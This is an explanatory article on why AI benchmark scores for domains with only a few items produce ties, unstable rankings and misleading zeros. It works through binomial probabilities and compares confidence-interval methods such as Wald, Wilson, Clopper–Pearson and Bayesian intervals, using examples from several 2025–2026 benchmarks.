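# Small samples per domain in AI benchmarks: tied scores, unstable rankings and how to report them

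## How benchmarks end up with only a few questions per domain

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure and compare what they can do. Publishers often report a score for each subject area along with the overall score. The subject scores have the same format as the overall score, a percentage with perhaps a decimal place, but each is based on far fewer questions, sometimes only one or two.

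Suppose a benchmark has two questions on tax law. System A answers both correctly and scores 100%, system B answers one correctly and scores 50%, and system C misses both and scores 0%. These scores don't establish that A has mastered tax law, that B is half as good, or that C shouldn't be used for tax returns. A and C differ by only two answers, and B might have come first if the benchmark's author had written a different pair of questions. Systems often tie in domains this small because the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%.

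### Terms

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, which a grader marks right or wrong unless stated otherwise. A *domain* is a subject area that the benchmark's builders use to group items, such as chemistry or tax law. A *question type* is the form of an item or the skill it tests, such as multiple choice, numerical answer or comparison. A *cell* is the set of items that share a domain, or a domain and a question type, and get their own score; the two tax questions make up a cell. A *system* is whatever the table ranks, either a model alone or a model with tools such as web search. A *run* is one complete attempt by a system at a set of items. Repeated runs use the same items, so they don't increase the number of items in a cell.

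### How splitting uses up the items

If builders sort N items by D domains and T question types, each combination of domain and type holds N / (D × T) items on average. A benchmark with 100 items and 12 domains averages only 8.3 items per domain. Sorting the same items by 10 question types as well creates 120 combinations, with an average of 0.83 items each. At least 20 of these combinations must be empty, because there are only 100 items. Putting ten items in every combination would take 1,200 items.

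*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports, on 100 queries, each labelled with one of 12 domains and one of 10 task types. The queries are spread unevenly across domains: technology has 20, finance 17 and science 13, which together make up half of the benchmark, while eight of the other domains have between 2 and 8 each. The six most common task types account for 82 queries, which leaves 18 for the other four. If every domain had the same mix of task types, the fullest cell (technology queries that ask for a decision or recommendation) would hold three or four queries, and a domain with two queries would average about a tenth of a query in each of the four rarest task types. Graders score the reports against detailed rubrics instead of marking them right or wrong, which allows many different scores on one query but doesn't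 increase the number of queries.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, shows how much the cells of a single table can differ. Its 500 tasks come from 12 Python code repositories, and each requires a system to write a patch that resolves a real issue and passes a set of tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of those tests were too lenient. They wrote stricter tests and counted the "strengthened" tasks in each repository, meaning those where at least one previously passing patch now failed.

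| Repository | Tasks | Strengthened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| django | 231 | 102 | 44.2% |
| sympy | 75 | 34 | 45.3% |
| sphinx | 44 | 35 | 79.5% |
| matplotlib | 34 | 22 | 64.7% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 9 | 28.1% |
| astropy | 22 | 18 | 81.8% |
| xarray | 22 | 9 | 40.9% |
| pytest | 19 | 9 | 47.4% |
| pylint | 10 | 5 | 50.0% |
| requests | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| seaborn | 2 | 2 | 100.0% |
| flask | 1 | 1 | 100.0% |

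The rates here describe the benchmark's tests rather than the systems that take it, but they are easy to misread in the same way. In their caption, Yu and colleagues contrast small repositories such as seaborn and flask, at 100%, with large ones such as django and sympy, at around 40%, which suggests that size is related to the rate. Across all 500 tasks the rate is 50.2%, and at that rate three tasks picked at random would all be strengthened about one time in eight. The next smallest repositories, requests and pylint, are at 62.5% and 50.0%, which doesn't support the pattern. The table prints the counts next to the percentages, so readers can check this themselves.

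Many tables leave out the number of questions per domain. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix bugs on their own in 100 repositories, and lists the percentage of bugs that ten model variants each resolved in each repository. Nine variants have a result for arrow-py: three score 25.0% and six score 0.0%. These scores would fit a repository with four bugs, of which no variant fixed more than one. The scores for click are 46.2%, 23.1%, 15.4%, 7.7% and 0.0%, all multiples of one thirteenth, so it probably has 13 bugs. Readers can often infer the count this way from the smallest step between scores. The method fails for rows such as agda, where every variant scores 0.0%, because zero out of three and zero out of 300 give the same percentage.

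Mathematics has the same problem at the research level. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) described it as having around 300 problems in 23 categories, which is about 13 per category on average, though some had fewer than 3. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. The effects of these changes on a model's score may partly cancel out across hundreds of problems, but a category of two has too few problems for that. If errors fell at random, such a category had about a two in three chance of containing at least one problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

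It is not always obvious what to count as one item. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 research tasks in six domains, from 25 in technology down to 9 in healthcare and pharmaceuticals. Each task is a grid of eight entities by eight questions, and the grader scores all 64 answers separately. (The paper calls each answer a "cell", a different use of the word from the one above.) Healthcare could therefore be counted as 9 items or 576. The effective number is somewhere in between, because the 64 answers in a grid concern one industry and draw on much of the same evidence, so a system that misreads one company's filing may get several of them wrong. Someone who treats the domain as 576 separate questions will be too confident in its score.

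### Why builders accept small cells

Benchmarks end up with few questions per domain mostly because good items are expensive to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a dataset for contract understanding with 510 labelled documents across 25 contract types, or an average of 20 per type. Law students labelled the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or about $3,900 per document. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and someone with that expertise has to write and check it first. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's separate collection of unsolved problems, describes its items as labour intensive to create, and Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions to help pay for more problems. Benchmarks built on expert work therefore tend to have tens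 or hundreds of items per task, where older ones had thousands.

Benchmark builders with a budget of 100 items usually spread them over many domains. Ye and colleagues present their spread as a way to keep a narrow set of topics from dominating the evaluation. This is sensible for the overall score, because a total over 12 subjects is a better guide to general research ability than a total over two. Having few items per subject does little harm until the same items are also used for a table of scores by subject, which the budget didn't allow for.

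Often nobody chose the number of questions in each domain. SWE-bench tasks come from issues that developers reported and then fixed with a tested change, so a large, busy project like django supplies many tasks and flask only a few. MiroEval, by design, preserves the topic distribution of real users' requests in 65 of its 100 queries. If users ask about technology ten times as often as about education, a benchmark that preserves this distribution will have ten times as many technology questions. Evening out the domains would make their scores steadier, but the overall score would reflect real use less closely.

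### How common the practice is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available count of how many benchmark articles report scores for subsets of a task. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced or substantially modified a language-model benchmark, all from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded whether each article gave scores for specific subsets, which could be difficulty levels as well as domains. The published tally is 363 yes and 91 no, so about 80% of the coded answers were yes. This is a share of answers rather than articles because the tally adds up to 454, more than the number of articles.

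Only 16.0% of the articles, about 71 of the 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all 71 also reported subset scores, well over half of the 445 articles reported subset scores without either. The exact figures are uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), but the gap between the number of articles with subset scores and the number with statistics is far too wide for coding disagreements to explain.

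Subset scores also take almost no extra work to produce. In 322 of 448 coded answers, the reviewers found that the article described extra labels on its items, such as topic or difficulty, and breaking down scores by an existing label takes a line of code. The reviewers' form had a space for notes on dataset size, which Bean and colleagues illustrated with the example of a test set that is very small for some subcategories.

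### What a score is a score of

People who publish such tables can argue that a score of 50% just records what happened, since the benchmark has two tax questions and the system answered one of them correctly. On this view, nobody drew a sample, so there is no sampling error and the table needs no error bar.

Whether this works depends on what the 50% is meant to measure. A February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), separates two quantities that a single percentage usually doesn't distinguish. *Benchmark accuracy* is the success rate on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is the expected success rate on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

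Let pᵢ be the probability that a system gets item i right on any one run. Benchmark accuracy on n items is then (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, and generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole population of possible items. Suppose a system always gets the first of two tax questions right and always gets the second wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, and every run will show 50%. A system with an even chance on each question also has a benchmark accuracy of 50%, but a single run will show 0% a quarter of the time and 100% another quarter. So even a claim about only these two items needs some allowance for run-to-run noise, unless the system answers the same way every time.

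NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One task is word problems about simple tables, and the other is judging whether logical arguments are valid. According to a regression model, repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results for table problems than for arguments, but performance varied more between table problems than between arguments. Rerunning a small set of table problems would therefore change the score little, while replacing them with new ones could change it a good deal.

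For generalized accuracy the defence fails, because the choice of items also adds error. The two systems' scores above give little indication of how either would do on a third tax question. NIST finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on the same data, and notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's items without differing significantly on the wider population of questions those items represent. The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, at least when the benchmark has many items. It may not be valid with only two.

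Almost everyone who looks up a domain score wants to know how well a system handles the domain in general. A firm choosing a system for its tax department will never ask it the two tax questions in the benchmark. Some claims are narrower, such as "this system resolved the flask task in SWE-bench Verified", which is about one task and is either true or false. Reporting the same result as "this system scores 100% on flask" makes it sound like a claim about flask in general.

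The broad claim also requires that the items fairly represent a larger population of questions, and an error bar cannot show that they do. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that allows no calculators. AIME questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them, however many a system answered, would not predict success with larger numbers.

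## Why small cells produce ties at 0% and 50%

A cell with n items has only n + 1 possible scores, from none correct to all correct. With two items, the possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. If ten systems are tested on two items, at least four must share a score, because three systems at each score would make only nine. Ten systems can't all get different scores unless the cell has at least nine items.

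That is the minimum. Ties are usually more common, because systems don't spread evenly over the available scores.

### How often systems tie by chance

Suppose a system has a true success rate p in a domain (its generalized accuracy), and the benchmark's builder picks n items from the domain at random. The binomial formula gives the probability that the system gets exactly k of them right:

P(k correct) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

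If a system with a true rate of 30% answers two items, it gets neither right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, one right with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and both right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The most likely score is 0%, and even the closest possible score, 50%, is 20 points from the true rate.

If ten systems all have a true rate of 30% on a domain with two items, on average 4.9 of them score 0%, 4.2 score 50% and 0.9 score 100%. Assuming their results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets both items right and appears to lead the domain, although it is no better than the others.

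Now take two systems whose true rates differ by 20 points, at 50% and 30%. On two items, the better system scores higher if it gets one right and the other gets none, or if it gets both right and the other doesn't. The probability of this is 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.91 ≈ 47%. They tie 36% of the time, and the weaker system scores higher 17% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for larger cells, and its last column gives the chance of a tie between two systems that both have a true rate of 30%.

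| Items | 50% system scores higher | Tie | 30% system scores higher | Tie if both are at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 19% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 9% |

Going from two items per cell to ten removes two thirds of the ties but less than a third of the reversals. A ten-item cell still puts these two systems in the wrong order about one time in eight. With 50 items, the table will show one of two equally good systems ahead 91% of the time, so having few ties doesn't mean the ranking is reliable.

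### What a tie at 50% can mean

Several systems can score 50% on the same two items for different reasons, including chance. A system with an even chance of getting each item right scores 50% half the time, and some systems will have got the first item right while others got the second. Their scores would probably differ on a new pair of items.

Another is that the cell holds one easy item and one very hard one. If every system has a 95% chance on the easy item and a 5% chance on the hard one, each scores 50% with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and any two of them tie 82% of the time. Rerunning the test will usually give the same result. The 50% score reflects the difficulty of the two items more than the ability of the systems, which could differ a great deal on questions of medium difficulty.

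Guessing also produces scores of 50% when each question has two options, such as which of two compounds boils at the higher temperature. A system that guesses at random on two such questions scores 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. A system that can answer half the domain's questions has the same distribution of scores. With four options per question, a guesser scores 0% more often (56% of the time) and 50% less often (37.5% of the time).

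*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models choose between two candidates. To guard against position bias, each question appears twice with the candidates in opposite orders, and the main score counts it as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first candidate would average 50% over the two orders but score 0%, and random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 59.7%.

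The results for individual items help to tell these causes apart. If all the tied systems got the same item right, that item was probably easy and the other one hard. If they got different items right, chance or guessing is more plausible, and the question format shows whether guessing could have worked.

The cell score alone can mislead, because systems with the same score may have passed different cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, mostly orthopaedic, which clinicians had chosen because they expected pattern matching to fail on them. An orthopaedic surgeon graded each response as a pass or a fail, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Six of the seven systems passed exactly two of the 11 multiple-choice cases. No more than four systems passed any one of these cases, so the six could not all have passed the same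 two.

### Items that are hard for every system

The table of probabilities above assumes that different systems' results on an item are independent. Two such systems with success rates p₁ and p₂ agree on an item (both right or both wrong) with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that real systems can agree more often than this simply because they pass the same easy items and fail the same hard ones. The extra agreement equals twice the covariance between the two systems' success probabilities across items, which is positive when items that are easy for one tend to be easy for the other.

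In the extreme case of shared difficulty, the better system solves everything the weaker one solves, plus some other items. With true rates of 50% and 30%, the better system alone solves 20% of items, and both get the same result on the other 80%. On two items they then tie 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, compared with 36% if their results were independent. The better system scores higher the remaining 36% of the time and never scores lower. Shared difficulty therefore adds ties and removes reversals. Real benchmarks fall between this extreme and independence.

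ClinEdge is closer to independence than to this extreme, but its results still show shared difficulty. The seven systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%, with individual pass rates from 15.6% to 25.0%. If their results had been independent at those rates, we would expect about 6 of the 32 cases to have no passes, but 11 had none. All seven systems passed one case, which under independence would happen about once in 2,000 benchmarks of this size. On average, two systems got the same verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected under independence. For a typical pair of systems tested on two random cases, this extra agreement raises the chance of a tie from about 50% to about 59%.

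These shared failures would dominate any table of ClinEdge results by specialty, and Sharma and colleagues sensibly don't publish one. Rheumatology, internal medicine, ophthalmology, sports injury and hand surgery have one case each. In about a third of the cases, all seven systems failed, and a specialty whose only case was one of these would show 0% for every system.

The score of a one-case cell can also depend on the question format. Six of the patient scenarios appear twice, once as multiple choice and once as free response. All seven systems passed the free-response version of one cervical spine case, but only one system passed the multiple-choice version. A cell with only that case would show either seven scores of 100% or six of 0% and one of 100%, depending on which version the builder kept.

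The pattern is stronger in materials science. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 330 multiple-choice problems based on recent and older experimental studies. All five solved 105 problems and none solved 129, so their results differed on only 96. Of those 96, 35 were solved by exactly one model and 61 by two to four, so the models' average rate of exact answers was between 41% and 49%. If their successes were independent, we would expect at most about 23 problems that no model solved and at most about 9 that all five solved.

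The share of unsolved problems ranges from 17% to 56% depending on the domain. Two problems picked at random would both be unsolved about 31% of the time in the domain at 56%, and about 3% of the time in the domain at 17%.

"Unsolved" here means that no model chose exactly the right set of options. In 232 of the problems, more than one option is correct, and a model that picks some of the correct options and no wrong ones gets half credit. Models can therefore get different scores on a problem that none of them solved. Half credit also makes 50% a possible score for a one-item cell, which could otherwise score only 0% or 100%. It breaks some ties, but in a further analysis of six models (the same five and one that the researchers had adapted to materials science), all six got the same score on 153 of the 330 problems.

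The reason systems fail together is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it is the training data shared by different companies' systems. Jo and colleagues tested this kind of explanation using 72 language models' answers to 14,042 questions. They found that most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once their statistical model accounted for differences in question difficulty. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same language models' answers, so a weakness common to all the models would look like a set of hard questions.

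In ClinEdge, a majority of systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, which is some evidence beyond shared failure. Difficulty alone wouldn't make systems agree on which wrong answer to give. But several of the wrong options were answers systems had already given in free-response form, which made agreement more likely. Either explanation would produce the same ties.

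Defective questions can also cause ties at 0%. *MMGist* (2026) reports the results of 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 existing benchmarks. All 12 models got 695 of the questions wrong, and manual checks found defects in 27.8% of those, such as a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of all the questions. If nearly half the questions are that easy, two picked at random will both be easy about a quarter of the time, and most systems will then tie at 100%.

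*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, asked 17 groups with domain experts to review its 20 hardest and 20 easiest questions in one shuffled list. The reviewers recommended changing or removing 16 of the hardest and 5 of the easiest. A defective question has little effect on a total over hundreds of items, but in a two-item cell, one wrong answer key can limit every competent system to 50%, and two can reduce them all to 0%.

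### What a row of zeros hides

A system with true rate p scores 0% on n independent items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this probability stays close to 1 even for fairly large n, so systems whose true rates differ by a large factor can all score 0%.

In the bug-finding benchmark *SWE-sweep*, the strongest configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh" reasoning) resolves 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs and the weakest (Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite) resolves 0.1%. At those rates, on a repository with four bugs, Sol would score zero 82% of the time and Flash Lite 99.6% of the time. To have at least an even chance of resolving one bug, Sol would need 15 bugs and Flash Lite 693, but the largest repository has 239. So if every configuration scores 0.0% on a repository, as happens with agda, that is no reason to think they are equally good at finding its bugs.

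Bug fixes in the same repository also don't succeed or fail independently. SWE-sweep counts a bug as resolved only if the repository's original tests still pass after the agent has made all its changes. An agent that fixes three bugs and breaks one existing feature can therefore score 0.0%, the same as an agent that found no bugs. This makes zeros more common than the formula predicts.

The same loss of information happens at 100% when items are too easy, but readers tend to draw a stronger conclusion from 0%, that the system can't do the task at all. In a two-item cell, a system with a true rate of 30% scores zero about half the time. An interval around a score of zero shows which true rates are still plausible.

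### Why the smallest cells come first and last

Scores also vary more in small cells, so these cells tend to appear at the top and bottom of a table. The standard deviation of a cell's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of items. At a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 35 percentage points for two items, 7 points for 50 items and 3.3 points for 231 items.

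Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces a series of expensive mistakes to ignorance of this relationship. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, as are those with the highest. In a county of 100 people, zero deaths from the disease puts the rate among the lowest, and one death puts it among the highest.

Schools show the same pattern. Wainer and a colleague compared fifth-grade test scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. The smallest 3% of schools had six of the 50 best results, four times their share, and nine of the 50 worst. The best results alone seemed to support the movement to break up large schools, and foundations had by then spent more than a billion dollars on making schools smaller.

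The SWE-bench Verified table by Yu and colleagues in the previous section has this problem at the top, where flask, with one task, and seaborn, with two, both score 100%. If every task had the overall 50.2% chance of being solved, flask would score 100% about half the time and 0% otherwise, and seaborn would score 100% about a quarter of the time. Django, with 231 tasks, would score 60% or higher less than once in 500 times.

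Pooling the small cells is a better way to check whether a repository's size is related to its rate. The four smallest repositories (flask, seaborn, requests and pylint) have 13 strengthened tasks out of 21, or 62%. A result at least that high would occur about one time in five at the overall rate, so it is weak evidence that small repositories have worse tests.

The repositories do seem to differ, but the evidence comes from sphinx and astropy, which are further down the table. Sphinx has 35 strengthened tasks out of 44, which would happen less than once in 10,000 times at the overall rate. Astropy has 18 out of 22, which would happen less than once in 400 times at the same rate. A reader who sorts the table by percentage sees flask and seaborn first and may overlook the two results that need explaining.

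Pooling can also reveal a real relationship between size and score. In SWE-sweep, Sol resolves 14.9% of the bugs in the 56 repositories with fewer than 25 bugs, but only 2.2% in the 17 repositories with 75 or more. Wainer also found that larger schools had better average scores among eleventh-graders, the opposite of what the foundations expected.

Extreme scores in small cells are not always due to chance. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, and found weak tests in 97 of them. TypeScript had the fewest tasks of the four languages and the lowest rate of weak tests, at 2 out of 11. At the overall rate of 64.7%, a count that low would occur less than once in 400 times, so chance is a poor explanation even after allowing for the choice of the lowest of four languages. Eleven tasks can reveal a very large difference like this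 one, but one or two can't.

Item counts alone are often enough to predict where extreme scores will occur. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) tests teams of AI agents on 250 coding scenarios from ten repositories. Django and astropy supply 221 of these, leaving 29 for the other eight repositories. The best team of frontier models solves 35.2% of all scenarios. If it were equally good in every repository, and the 29 scenarios were spread as evenly as possible over the eight, it would still have about an 85% chance of scoring 0% in at least one of them.

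## Putting an interval on one cell

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit a cell's score. If someone repeatedly drew new samples of items from the domain and computed an interval from each with the same method, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The actual percentage is the method's *coverage*. In small cells, the most common method has coverage far below 95%, so scores look more certain than they are.

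The true rate here is generalized accuracy, and the formulas below assume that the items are independent random draws from the domain.

### Why the usual formula fails

For k correct answers out of n, with a score of p̂ = k/n, the usual interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time.

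If a system gets 0 of 2 items right, the standard error is √(0 × 1/2) = 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this means the system can never answer a question in the domain correctly, which two wrong answers cannot establish. If it gets 1 of 2 right, the standard error is 35 points and the interval runs from −19% to 119%, which includes every possible accuracy as well as impossible ones.

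With two items, the Wald interval contains the true rate p only if the system gets exactly one right. That happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% for a true rate of 30% and never more than 50%. Averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 33% of the time.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does no better. It resamples the cell's results with replacement thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If both answers were wrong, every resample has two wrong answers, so the interval again runs from 0% to 0%. If one was right, a quarter of the resamples score 0% and a quarter score 100%, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Coverage is therefore the same, 2p(1 − p).

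### Three intervals that still work

The Wald formula breaks down at 0% because it estimates the standard error from the score itself. Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by taking each possible true rate p in turn and using the standard error that the score would have if p were correct. It keeps every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

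For 0 of 2, this condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/2). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 1.92 × (1 − p), so the upper limit is 1.92/2.92 = 65.8%. Solving the same inequality for any score gives the general formula:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 1 of 2, the Wilson interval is 9.5% to 90.5%. Its centre is the score the cell would have with about two more successes and two more failures. The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies this by adding exactly two of each and then applying the usual formula. Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes its performance as close to Wilson's, but at 0 of 2 the Agresti–Coull interval runs from −4% to 71%, so the negative part still has to be cut off.

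The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly, with no normal approximation. It discards a true rate if that rate would produce a count as low as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count as high less than 2.5% of the time. The limits therefore solve two equations:

P(k or fewer correct, given the upper limit) = 2.5%

P(k or more correct, given the lower limit) = 2.5%

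For 0 of 2, the first equation is (1 − p)² = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 84.2%, and the lower limit is 0%. For 1 of 2, the first equation is 1 − p² = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 98.7%, and the second is 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.025, which gives a lower limit of 1.3%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and every n, but its intervals are wider than 95% coverage requires. With two items, its coverage never drops below 97.5%.

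A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing beliefs about the true rate before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed answers, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, gives the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the interval is the middle 95% of it. After 0 of 2, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)³. Setting this to 2.5% gives an upper limit of 70.8%, and setting it to 97.5% gives a lower limit of 0.8%. After 1 of 2, the interval runs from 9.4% to 90.6%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in the interval, a claim that a confidence interval doesn't justify.

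| Method | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −19.3% to 119.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 65.8% | 9.5% to 90.5% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 84.2% | 1.3% to 98.7% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.8% to 70.8% | 9.4% to 90.6% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The upper limits from the last three methods differ by up to 18 points for a score of 0 out of 2, but by less than one point for 0 out of 20. Still, no method makes a two-item cell informative. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 2 runs from 34.2% to 100%, so a true rate of 50% is compatible with both the lowest and the highest possible score.

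In the SWE-bench Verified table, the same formula gives an interval of 21% to 100% for flask (1 of 1) and 34% to 100% for seaborn (2 of 2). Both intervals contain the overall rate of 50.2%. The interval for sphinx (35 of 44) runs from 65% to 89%, which is entirely above that rate.

### What a score of zero can rule out

When a system fails every item, the useful question is how high its true rate could still be. Only the upper limit matters, so the whole 5% error allowance can go on that side. The limit is the true rate at which the probability of failing all n items, (1 − p)ⁿ, is exactly 5%:

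(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in medicine in 1983. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, they stressed that seeing no adverse events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

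| Items, all failed | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 150% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

At two items the rule gives an impossible rate, because p isn't small there, but at 100 items it is almost exact. It always errs on the high side, so it never overstates the evidence from a zero. The exact one-sided limits here are lower than the Clopper–Pearson limits in the earlier table (77.6% against 84.2% for two items) because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, rather than 5%.

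*Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a quantum computing paper, is a good model for reporting a zero. It reports zero successes with exact upper limits on the success rate, 22.09% for 12 trials and 9.50% for 30, and does not treat the zero as evidence that success is impossible.

The distinction matters most when people treat a zero as evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. A system that fails both tasks in a two-task domain might still succeed at as many as 78% of such tasks. With no successes, the upper limit falls below 50% after five failures and below 10% after 29. Even when the limit is low, the risk may be substantial if a user can keep trying. If the true success rate were 13.9%, the limit after 20 failures, a user who brought ten new tasks of the same kind would have a 78% chance of getting at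 least one solved.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the same problem for tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts would have a 73.1% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test suite the paper reviews has 2,100.

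All these limits depend on what n counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while a Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these numbers should be used in the formula as n independent trials. A hundred failed attempts at one task put an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate for that task, but the domain still has only one item.

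A published 0% with no count is worse, because it may not even be a zero. One success in 250 rounds to 0%.

### How the methods perform in simulations

In a 2025 ICML paper, Bowyer and colleagues compared the intervals on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They computed CLT (Wald), bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each type contained the true rate.

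The CLT and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 items, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

Much of the CLT interval's shortfall in coverage comes from scores of 0% and 100%, where the interval has zero width and must miss the true rate. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all n + 1 possible scores on n items, and half of three-item benchmarks end with 0 or 3 correct answers. Coverage therefore can't exceed 50% with three items, 82% with ten or 94% with thirty, at any nominal confidence level. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found the same pattern at a sample size of 20, with mean coverage of 85.1% for Wald and 95.3% for Wilson.

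These are averages over true rates, and Wilson's coverage is lower for some rates than for others. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. Coverage can be even lower in smaller cells. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for repeated runs of AI agents and describes their coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs. An exact calculation for three runs supports this on average, with coverage of 95.6% over all true rates, but coverage drops to about 83% near a true rate of 6% or 94%.

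Bowyer and colleagues also applied the methods to a real benchmark of 20 questions from LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents. In this benchmark, an agent types strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some models' CLT intervals collapsed to zero width, and others extended beyond 0% or 100%. With 20 questions, eight of the 21 possible scores cause one of these failures. Scores of 0 and 20 correct give zero width, and scores of 1 to 3 and 17 to 19 correct give limits outside the possible range. They saw the same failures on the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME competition.

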